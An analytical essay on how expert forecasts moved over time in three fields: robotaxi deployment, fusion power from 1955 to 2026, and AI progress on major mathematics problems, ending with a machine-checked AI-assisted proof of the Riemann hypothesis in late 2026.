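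In 2021, experts expected large-scale robotaxis in about five years. In 2023 they expected them in six or seven years, and in 2025 in five. The expected date slipped by about a year for each year that passed, so the change was not abrupt.

The surveys have weaknesses. The respondents worked for companies that were raising or spending money on the technology, and McKinsey sells advice to such companies. In 2021 the start-ups gave earlier dates than the established manufacturers, so a different mix of the two would have changed the result. The first survey had 75 respondents and the third had 91, and companies left the industry in between, so a one-year shift may be due to who replied. "Large scale" is also vague. Nearly half the 2025 respondents were Europeans, whose region had only pilot projects, and they may have been thinking of a worldwide rollout.

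Respondents to the 2021 survey gave their firmest date for private cars that drive themselves on highways at Level 4, which they expected by 2024 or 2025. In July 2026, IIHS still described even Level 3 cars as very rare. Opinion about private cars has changed more than opinion about taxis. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market to go to Level 3 or higher. By 2025, only 39% did, and 49% thought buyers in 2035 would mostly have an improved form of Level 2.

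About 60% of respondents named regulation as the main obstacle in both 2021 and 2023, but in 2025 they ranked high costs first. McKinsey interprets this as a sign that the industry is moving from development to deployment. That is plausible, but the change could equally mean that people have stopped expecting a cheap product.

### The service on the streets

While these dates slipped, Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek noted that at this rate Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026.

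Waymo's growth slowed. It was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), so the doubling time had lengthened to more than a year. Extrapolating from the fast early period misled people about rides in 2025 much as it had misled them about the technology in 2015, although the error was far smaller.

The best recent figures are for California, where companies have to report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Rides over the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, and Waymo's remote staff helped a car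 about four times per hundred rides.

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A Bloomberg breakdown, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles and at least 1,500 elsewhere. If the cars elsewhere were even half as busy as those in California, Waymo provided nearly half a million rides a week nationally in September.

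By late October Waymo's service covered 15 American cities. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that a single week's expansion was about as big as Tesla's whole service area in Houston. China has a comparable industry, with more than 250,000 commercial rides a week against more than 450,000 in the United States, according to McKinsey.

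Waymo is still expanding more slowly than it planned. In February 2026 it intended to enter more than 20 further cities that year, but by the end of October it had added about nine. It wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo is also expensive. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

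The safety record is better than most forecasters in 2018 would have predicted. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. By June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had on similar streets. These are the company's figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study of the years 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines*, the institute's paper, used crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and the cars had driven too few miles in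 Austin to support a conclusion. The paper also found that the driverless cars were seldom the ones that struck the other vehicle.

*Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo's total had passed 300 million miles by late October 2026. That exceeds the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, published ten years earlier, but it doesn't complete the proof. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also counts crashes in which the driver was not at fault. The human rate also covers rural highways, whereas Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets that the company mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has also changed its software over those miles, so the total combines the records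 of different versions.

Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which is more in an hour than Waymo has driven in its entire history. This helps explain how executives could postpone their date for "large scale" even as rides grew 25-fold. Connected Automated Driving's 2025 roadmap, *Autonomous Vehicles*, forecast large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. By the autumn of 2026, Waymo alone was running in 15 cities, though with only a few dozen cars in several of them.

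### A break or a slide

After 2018, the predicted dates for self-driving cars mostly moved later, although newspapers treated these years as a collapse of confidence. The closures of Argo and Cruise's robotaxi service support that impression.

Waymo's target gives the cleanest comparison because the company named the same number twice. In March 2018 it expected 20,000 vehicles by about 2022, and in October 2026 it expected 20,000 by the end of 2027. Its expected date slipped five years in eight and a half years, or about seven months per year. McKinsey's respondents pushed their dates back by about a year for each year that passed.

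The retractions came after the crash in Tempe, but their timing fits the companies' own deadlines better, so the crash may not have been the trigger. Four of the seven promises in the table fell due between 2019 and 2021. A company can keep repeating a date until it is close, as GM did until July 2019. Because many companies had chosen similar dates, they had to back down at about the same time. This would have looked like a sudden loss of faith even if every engineer's private estimate had been slipping steadily since 2015. At least one engineer, Urmson, had doubts two years before the crash, when he said "three years or thirty."

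The forecasts changed gradually, but the companies' decisions were abrupt because a board can't close a subsidiary gradually as its prospects worsen. It keeps funding the subsidiary until the expected return falls too low, and then stops. Ford, for example, promised self-driving cars for 2021, narrowed the promise in 2019, postponed it to 2022 and then closed Argo.

This judgement is firmer for the years after 2021 than for those before. Nobody asked the industry the same question every year between 2015 and 2020, and McKinsey's surveys started too late to catch any drop of several years in private opinion during 2018 or 2019. Krafcik's "decades" may reflect such a drop. But he was talking about self-driving cars becoming common everywhere, while the promises had mostly been about a first service in a few cities. Within a month of his remark, Waymo was charging passengers in the suburbs of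 Phoenix, with a safety driver in most of the cars.

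## Fusion power, 1955 to 2026

Most fusion scientists have predicted that fusion power was twenty or more years away, so they have seldom had to withdraw a prediction because its date had arrived, as self-driving car companies did. Opinion in the field has still shifted sharply, over a British machine in 1958 and a Soviet one in 1969. Both shifts concerned whether a particular machine worked, and neither did much to change when people expected fusion to produce electricity.

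### What a reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide at great speed. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and even that needs more than 100 million degrees. The plasma must also be dense enough for frequent collisions and hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply the temperature (in kiloelectronvolts, or keV, each about 11.6 million degrees) by the number of nuclei per cubic metre and by the confinement time, which is roughly how many seconds the plasma takes to lose its heat. The product must reach about 3 × 10²¹ for the reaction to sustain itself. Gain is the fusion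 energy released divided by the energy that lasers or other heating equipment deliver. A gain of 1 is far too low for a power station, which loses energy both in heating the fuel and in turning heat into electricity.

### Bhabha's forecast and the ZETA claim

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. Time magazine reported his prediction that fusion would provide useful electric power by 1975. Some of the scientists present thought this highly optimistic, and Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project. The Indian think tank Gateway House quotes Bhabha as predicting only that someone would find a method of releasing the energy in a controlled way within two decades. That wording is loose enough that *On the history of the research into controlled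 thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) considers him right in a certain sense, because most laboratories had settled on one type of machine by 1975, although none of those machines produced electricity.

On 24 January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, presented the ZETA machine to some 400 journalists at the Harwell laboratory. ZETA drove a large current through deuterium in a ring-shaped chamber, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls. It had held its plasma for thousandths of a second, while earlier machines had managed only millionths. It had also given off neutrons, which deuterium nuclei release when they fuse. According to *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history from ITER, the organisation building a large international fusion reactor in France, Cockcroft first warned that nobody had proved where the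 neutrons came from. After repeated questions from the journalists, he said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion. The next day the Daily Mail announced "Unlimited fuel for millions of years."

The neutrons were weak evidence, because an unstable plasma produces them too. Its electric fields can drive a few nuclei into others at high speed while the rest of the gas stays much too cold for fusion. Soviet physicists had made this mistake in July 1952 and corrected it after their leader, Lev Artsimovich, insisted on thorough checks. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet nuclear programme, had described the problem in a lecture at Harwell in 1956. Stronger evidence for ZETA was that the number of neutrons roughly matched what fusion would produce at 5 million degrees. But Harwell had inferred that temperature from light given off by impurities in the gas, and its estimate was far too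 high. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer objected at once that theory could not account for such a temperature.

Nuclei in a hot gas move in every direction, so neutrons from true fusion should show no preferred direction. In February and March 1958, Basil Rose used equipment from the same hangar to show that ZETA's neutrons did have a preferred direction, which reversed when he reversed the current. This settled the matter, and Harwell withdrew its fusion claim on 16 May.

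ZETA was a false alarm, like the "cold fusion" claim of 1989, but it mostly affected newspaper headlines. On the day he was most confident, Cockcroft told reporters that fusion power would take at least ten years and might take fifty. His best guess, according to Time, was "twenty plus", meaning 1978 or later, slightly later than Bhabha's 1975. Journalists asked Bhabha again at the next Geneva conference, a few months after the withdrawal. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, he answered "Twenty minus two", which works out to 1976. Neither the claim nor its collapse changed the experts' dates much.

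Some politicians were more impressed. Jo Grimond, the Liberal leader, told the House of Commons that fusion power would certainly come and asked ministers to consider what it meant for coal and for Scottish hydroelectric schemes. R. A. Butler replied for the government that the remaining work was "of uncertain duration" (Hansard). Sebastian Pease, who later ran Britain's fusion laboratory, wrote in his foreword to Hendry and Lawson (1993), *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960*, that excitement had overridden the judgement of the people in charge and left a lasting impression on politicians and the public.

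### T-3 and the British thermometer

The ZETA affair also accidentally helped a rival design, the tokamak, in which strong external coils keep the plasma stable while a current flowing through the plasma holds it together. Vitaly Shafranov and a colleague in Moscow knew about ZETA only from newspapers and wrongly guessed that it worked like a tokamak of their own. The calculations they did to understand it were useful to the team planning T-3, a larger version of that tokamak.

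For years, plasma leaked out of its magnetic container at a rate that seemed the same in every machine and would have made a reactor hopeless. Shafranov and colleagues describe a period of profound pessimism beginning in the second half of the 1950s. Better signs appeared from 1961. In 1965 Artsimovich told an international conference that his tokamaks held their heat almost ten times longer than the supposedly universal leak rate allowed. Spitzer, who summed up the experiments at the meeting, thought this was not yet proof, and few laboratories outside the Soviet Union changed course.

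In August 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team reported a temperature of about 10 million degrees in T-3 and a confinement time above a hundredth of a second. Many of the foreign scientists doubted the temperature because the measurement was indirect and they remembered ZETA. Artsimovich invited the British to measure it themselves, and a team from the Culham laboratory took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow. They shone a laser through the plasma and measured the light scattered by its electrons. Moving electrons shift the light's colour, so the spread of colours gives the electrons' speeds and therefore their temperature.

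By early August 1969 the team had fired the laser into 88 bursts of plasma, and most of the temperatures were near 10 million degrees, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reports temperatures from 0.1 to 1 keV, which agreed with results from other methods wherever the two could be compared.

If a sceptic gave the Soviet figure a 20% chance of being right, a laser measurement that confirmed it could raise that estimate to about 92%. This assumes that the laser would confirm a correct figure perhaps 95% of the time and a wrong one perhaps 2% of the time, so that confirmation was about 48 times as likely if the figure was right. The 1968 announcement could not have had the same effect, because ZETA had shown that an honest team could misinterpret its own plasma measurements.

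Princeton decided at once to convert its main machine, a stellarator of Spitzer's design that relied on external coils alone, into a tokamak. Six months later the converted machine matched T-3. Laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere in the United States also adopted the design, and from 1970 several American and European laboratories closed their other lines of work. Copying explains little of this rapid change of mind, since Princeton reproduced the result itself.

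T-3 was still far from a reactor. Its density was at most 3 × 10¹⁹ particles per cubic metre, so even with a temperature of 1 keV and a confinement time of a hundredth of a second, the product of the three was about 3 × 10¹⁷, ten thousand times too small. The expected date of fusion power hardly changed. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* records a headline from February 1968, six months before Novosibirsk, promising power within 30 years, or by 1998. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency, ERDA, chose 1998 as the reference date for a demonstration reactor.

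| Year stated | Who | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Control of fusion energy | by 1975 |
| 1958 | Cockcroft | Fusion power | 1978 or later |
| 1968 | Science News | Fusion power | by 1998 |
| 1976 | ERDA | Demonstration reactor | 1998 |
| 1995 | US fusion programme | Demonstration reactor | about 2025 |
| 2012 | European roadmap | Electricity from a demonstration plant | by 2050 |
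| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | by 2040 |

The expected date for fusion power slipped by 23 years in the 21 years from 1955 to 1976, and by 27 years in the 19 years from 1976 to 1995. The milestones differ between rows of the table, so the ratios are rough, but they are close to what we would see if fusion were always the same number of years away. The date did not change between 1968 and 1976, while the laboratories were changing machines.

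### Forty-five remarks

A list of prominent forecasts depends on who picks them. Takeda and colleagues tried to be more thorough by searching three publication databases for phrases such as "years away" and following up references. Their 45 sources included government documents and magazine articles. From each source they took the predicted number of years until fusion would be ready, using the midpoint of any range. They sorted the numbers into two groups, one for a demonstration plant that first sends power to a grid and one for the first commercial plant. If a writer didn't specify which plant they meant, Takeda and colleagues judged from the context.

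They then fitted two models to each group. The first is a straight line, which assumes that the wait changes at a constant rate. According to the paper's table of results, the wait shortened by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the next implies the correct order. At 2.5 years per decade, the expected date still slips by 7.5 years every decade. Neither slope is statistically significant. If there were no trend, scatter alone would produce slopes this large about one time in five or six.

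The second model, a curve, fits much better than the lines. It explains 34% of the variation for demonstration plants and 45% for commercial ones, against 7% and 8% for the lines. On these curves, the expected wait peaked in 2006 for the demonstration plant, at 29.2 years, and in 2001 for the commercial plant, at 53.0 years. The widely repeated figure of 17.8 years is for the demonstration plant only. It matches the curve in 2022, when the data end, and so implies a date of about 2040. On the same curve, the expected date was at its latest, about 2041, around 2017, so by 2022 it had moved about one year earlier.

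The poor quality of the entries is a bigger problem than the fitting. Takeda and colleagues assumed that anyone who quotes a forecast agrees with it, and about a dozen of their entries are versions of the old joke. For example, they counted a 2011 book whose stated purpose was to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away as a forecast of 50 years. A 2005 article by Stephen Dean supplies three of the numbers. Two of them come from its remark that commercial power was "another fifty years away", which they entered once as 50 years and once as 70, by counting the fifty years from a demonstration plant in 2025. They recorded a 2021 article about companies promising reactors in the 2030s as a forecast of 19 years, or 2040.

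Those errors matter less for judging whether the mood improved, which it probably did, than for judging whether it reversed abruptly, because a smooth curve with one bend will turn any jump into a gentle slope. For the same reason, the curves give weak support to the causes that Takeda and colleagues suggest, which are experiments at two large tokamaks in the late 1990s for commercial plants, and public milestones and new private companies around 2010 for demonstration plants. They acknowledge that the data cannot show whether the companies caused the optimism or benefited from it. Takeda is chief strategist of a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo notes beside a later interview in which he repeats the 17.8 years as what scientists believe now.

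### Ignition, December 2022

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, uses lasers instead of a magnetic container. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium so violently that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its lasers or other heating equipment had delivered.

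The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver those two megajoules, so the fusion energy released was about 1% of the electricity used. A power station that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would have needed about 750 megajoules of fusion energy from the same shot just to run its own lasers, about 240 times what the shot released. More efficient lasers would reduce that factor, and NIF's yield has since increased, reaching 8.6 megajoules in one shot in April 2025.

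Ignition was also less surprising than the coverage suggested. NIF had planned to reach it by 2012, and its failure to do so convinced many physicists that it might never succeed. But in August 2021, sixteen months before ignition, a shot released 1.3 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy, which gave people who followed the field a sign that ignition might be close.

There is little sign that the result changed anyone's expected date for fusion power by much. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, told the press conference that with enough investment a power plant might now be a few decades away, rather than the five decades people used to predict. Her estimate was vague and came from an interested party. Companies' dates did not obviously change. Takeda and colleagues cite an industry survey from earlier in 2022 in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during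 the 2030s. In July 2024, The Japan Times reported that many start-ups were aiming for between 2031 and 2035. *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) attributes the companies' existing optimism to new technology, especially superconducting tape that allows stronger magnets. Most of the companies don't use lasers. No survey asked the same fusion scientists for a date before and after December 2022, so a modest shift in private opinion could have gone unrecorded.

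### ITER's delay and the dates on offer in 2026

ITER, the international tokamak in France, is meant to produce 500 million watts of fusion power, ten times the heating power it receives. An older article in Physics Today lists 2019 as its starting date. The project later moved the date to 2025. In July 2024 its managers announced that research would begin in 2034 and that the machine would start using deuterium and tritium fuel in 2039, four years later than planned. They blamed the pandemic and faulty components, among other things, and estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

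The change in ITER's start date from 2025 to 2034 overstates the delay, since the 2025 plan was for a brief test of an incomplete machine and the 2034 plan is for a more complete one. Still, the project kept 2025 as its official date long after engineers could see that it was impossible. Like the car companies, it revised its expectation all at once, after years in which that expectation had become less and less plausible.

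Public and private timelines have since moved apart. The British government plans to finish a prototype power plant called STEP by 2040, and the European plan for a demonstration plant in the 2050s depends on results from ITER. The American company Helion signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in December 2024 that it would open a plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Because these dates span more than twenty years, one company's success, or a string of missed deadlines around 2030, could quickly move the median forecast a long way. Private companies need early dates to attract investors, which is a reason to discount those dates, but the public programmes' record on schedules is no reason to trust theirs more.

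### Were the forecasts conditional on money?

Fusion scientists usually answer the joke that fusion is always thirty years away by saying that they gave a date and a price, and governments did not pay. The documents largely support them. ERDA's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars, and could run between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress. The 1998 date came from one of several funding schedules. In 1980 Congress passed an act to speed up the work. According to Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2005), the act was never implemented, budgets fell through the 1980s and 1990s, and the country never built the next large machine in the plan.

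In 1995, too, the target date depended on funding. A review panel called a demonstration reactor by about 2025 reasonable if the money was available, according to the American Institute of Physics. The plan required annual spending to rise from $366 million to $860 million. Within a year, the government had cut the budget and dropped the date.

The estimated cost also changed less than the expected date. In 1990 the US energy department put the total cost of reaching a demonstration reactor at $29 billion, compared with $36 billion in the 1976 estimate, in the same dollars. Part of the drop came from assuming that other countries would share the work, but the estimate stayed roughly level for fourteen years while the date moved back, as would be expected if the scientists' reply were right.

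Laboratory results did little to increase American fusion funding. Annual spending was $29.2 million in 1958 and $33.3 million in 1972, according to *Starpower*, a congressional study. This was a fall after inflation, even though the laser measurements on the T-3 machine in Moscow had come three years before the later figure. After the oil crisis, the budget rose to $166.3 million by 1976. According to *Reflections on Fusion's History*, every sharp rise or fall in US support over about thirty years followed an outside event, and scientific progress brought small gains at best. A physicist could therefore have been right to take the T-3 results seriously and still keep a late date for fusion power, because that date depended on Congress.

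The reply does not apply to Bhabha, who attached no budget to his two-decade forecast and insisted that he was being conservative. It is also weaker for projects that did get money. NIF got its building and lasers and reached ignition ten years late. ITER has received many billions and will start at least fifteen years after the date given in Physics Today. A crash programme might have built several machines at once and learned faster, but these two are the best available evidence of whether funded fusion projects keep to schedule, and both ran late.

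A conditional forecast is also incomplete without an estimate of how likely its condition is. Suppose someone in 1976 was certain the plan would work if Congress funded it every year until 1998, but put the chance of that funding at one in four. Her probability of a reactor by 1998 should then have been little more than 25%, and her median date much later. The planners or their readers could have done this calculation, but most people who repeated "1998" did not, so when the budget fell in the 1980s it looked as if the physics had failed again.

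## Mathematics and AI proofs, 2022 to 2026

People who forecast what AI would do in mathematics wrote down their own probabilities, and several of their questions now have answers. Most of the evidence on fusion, by contrast, consists of remarks that somebody later turned into numbers.

### A gold medal at 2.3%

In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The superforecasters, people whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate, gave a 2.3% chance. The other participants, specialists in fields such as AI, gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025.

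An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so this miss alone is weak evidence that the superforecasters reasoned badly. The specialists did better on this question, giving the event 3.7 times the probability, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

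The forecasts were also nearly three years old when the medal came. Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody knows what the same people would have answered in June 2025.

The medal did not persuade everyone that AI would soon do harder mathematics. In July 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. He also listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data. He allowed that some of them might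 soon disappear, and the proof came sixteen months later.

### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. The median estimate was 60% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. The 277 respondents were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy institutes (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), so research mathematicians were not one of the groups.

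If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 would mean about a 6% chance in the first year. Most respondents probably expected AI to improve and would have given each early year a lower chance than that. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems within a year of the survey.

In November 2025, 230 volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of yes to the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On related questions at that time, the median forecast was September 2031 for the next solution to any of the six unsolved problems, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, and September 2072 for P versus NP, a problem about the limits of computers.

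These dates can be consistent, because a forecaster can expect some Millennium problem to be solved soon while expecting each particular one to stay unsolved for decades. If each of six problems independently has an 11% chance of being solved by a given date, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will be.

### A bet that one side gave up early

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750, odds that make sense only for someone who puts the chance of losing below 25%. He had said in the same conversation that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades.

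Daniel Litt changed his mind before his bet was settled. Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI companies on ten lemmas, small results used as steps in larger proofs, from their unreleased papers. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five in a week and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. In February he wrote of the bet, "I now expect to lose", and said he had slowly revised his expectations over a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

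He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI announced new results on ten open questions. No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*. "I was also wrong about the timelines," he said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He had imagined that a system able to write one paper of that quality could write any of them. But the models did excellent work in only a small part of mathematics, where their enormous knowledge made up for skills they lacked. His public estimate went from "a couple of decades" to "very soon" in seventeen months, although he said his private view had changed gradually.

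Others had reached this view before Litt. Besiroglu (2025) had opened a market on the same question, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The price implied a 63% chance in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. Litt was to judge the result, so his February remark ought to have raised the price, but in April it was no higher than in October. Traders may already have expected him to change his mind, or they may have doubted that AI could meet the limit of $100,000 per paper.

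### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, which had been open for eighty years. On 8 September the company announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute subject expertise.

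The announcement answered the expert panel's question fourteen years before its deadline. It also showed what a company could achieve with ten million dollars, a tiny fraction of a leading laboratory's budget. Chance played little part, since Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival proof. Forecasters who had learned from Go that a big effort can bring a date forward should have asked which problems the companies would fund next.

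The Navier–Stokes result was weaker evidence about the Riemann hypothesis in particular. Howlett reported in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that one mathematician compared the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. Computers took another nineteen years after that match to beat a top Go player. AI might have solved Navier–Stokes because the problem happened to suit it, and nothing in the announcement ruled out a similar wait for the other problems.

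There had also been a discouraging result in August, when Anthropic asked an unreleased version of its model, Claude, to attack the Riemann hypothesis and it failed. The attempt did produce a new result about the function at the centre of the problem, which Anthropic called an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the new theorem, but readers had also learned that a company was using its best models on the problem and getting publishable mathematics from them.

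### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026

A simple formula approximates the number of primes up to any number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error grows hardly faster than the square root of *x*. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies only that the error stays below *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1, such as 0.99. Nobody had proved such a bound until 2026.

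On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results (Quanta Magazine counts 377, and others count 706), including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already followed from this weaker version.

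The proof's method mattered more for forecasting. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. Anyone who stressed the first possibility had good reason to expect a long wait. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

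Suppose a forecaster in September gave a 10% chance that combining existing ideas would be enough to prove the full hypothesis. If she thought a proof like OpenAI's was ten times as likely when they were enough as when they weren't, seeing it would raise her estimate to 53%, enough to make a median forecast jump. A sceptic could answer that getting from a power of 0.99 down to one half might be much harder than getting below 1, and that many first advances have led nowhere.

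### Forty-one days

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a broader version called the generalised Riemann hypothesis. As a student he had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later. In the note that accompanied the proof, Alpöge lists the steps with dates:

- **6 October:** a determinant that applies a method of the Russian mathematician Stepanov. This was in OpenAI's release of that day.
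- **From 6 October:** a reading of another positive quantity as the same method in its weakest form, which Alpöge and Claude then set out to strengthen.
- **9 October:** a divisibility property of certain highly symmetrical curves.
- **From 19 October:** an identity modelled on the proof of a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had settled long before.
- **20 October:** a final switch to working with a function that counts the primes directly.
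- **16 November:** the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that vanishes several times at each solution. The polynomial's degree limits how many times it can vanish, and so limits the number of solutions. Repeated vanishing is hard to imitate with whole numbers, and most of the six weeks went into finding a substitute. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

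Claude compiled the list afterwards and left out the dead ends, so the work looks more direct than it must have been. The list is still the best record of the last stage of this reversal, and almost all of that stage was private. The only advance sign was the first step, which outsiders could have combined with two other public facts. Anthropic had already set Claude on the problem in August, and OpenAI had just spent about ten million dollars solving a Millennium problem, but outsiders could not have known from this that anyone was close to a solution.

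Experts do not always mention publicly what they notice in public evidence. Alpöge recalls that when he studied an earlier OpenAI result, on a conjecture of Ehrhart's, he noticed how accurately the proof handled a difficult equation and "immediately understood Navier-Stokes was going to fall". He also recognised Stepanov's method in another of the company's arguments, but writes that he did not comment on it publicly.

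By Alpöge's account, the last step of the proof came late on Sunday, 15 November, and he spent the following days settling with Anthropic's leaders when he could announce it. For most of a week, only a few people knew that a forecast of a proof in 2035 was wrong by nine years. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that when somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a forty-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its worst mistake, which it identified when shown the result, was to overlook that the question might be a hint, since people rarely ask about such a narrow window for no reason.

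### One day to check

Other mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of this importance, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Rubinstein ran four separate checks at the University of Waterloo, one with an independently written verifier, and all finished without errors on 21 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

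Opinion moved quickly in large part because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the check, so sceptics did not need to trust Anthropic. By contrast, foreign physicists believed the temperatures that the Soviet fusion team reported in 1968 only after measurements with a British laser confirmed them a year later.

The same tools also revealed that a rival proof was not ready. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written the 940-page manuscript without AI, and friends hurriedly announced it on the day of Alpöge's news. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. Before the claim could become a false alarm, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one unproved step equivalent to the hypothesis itself (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

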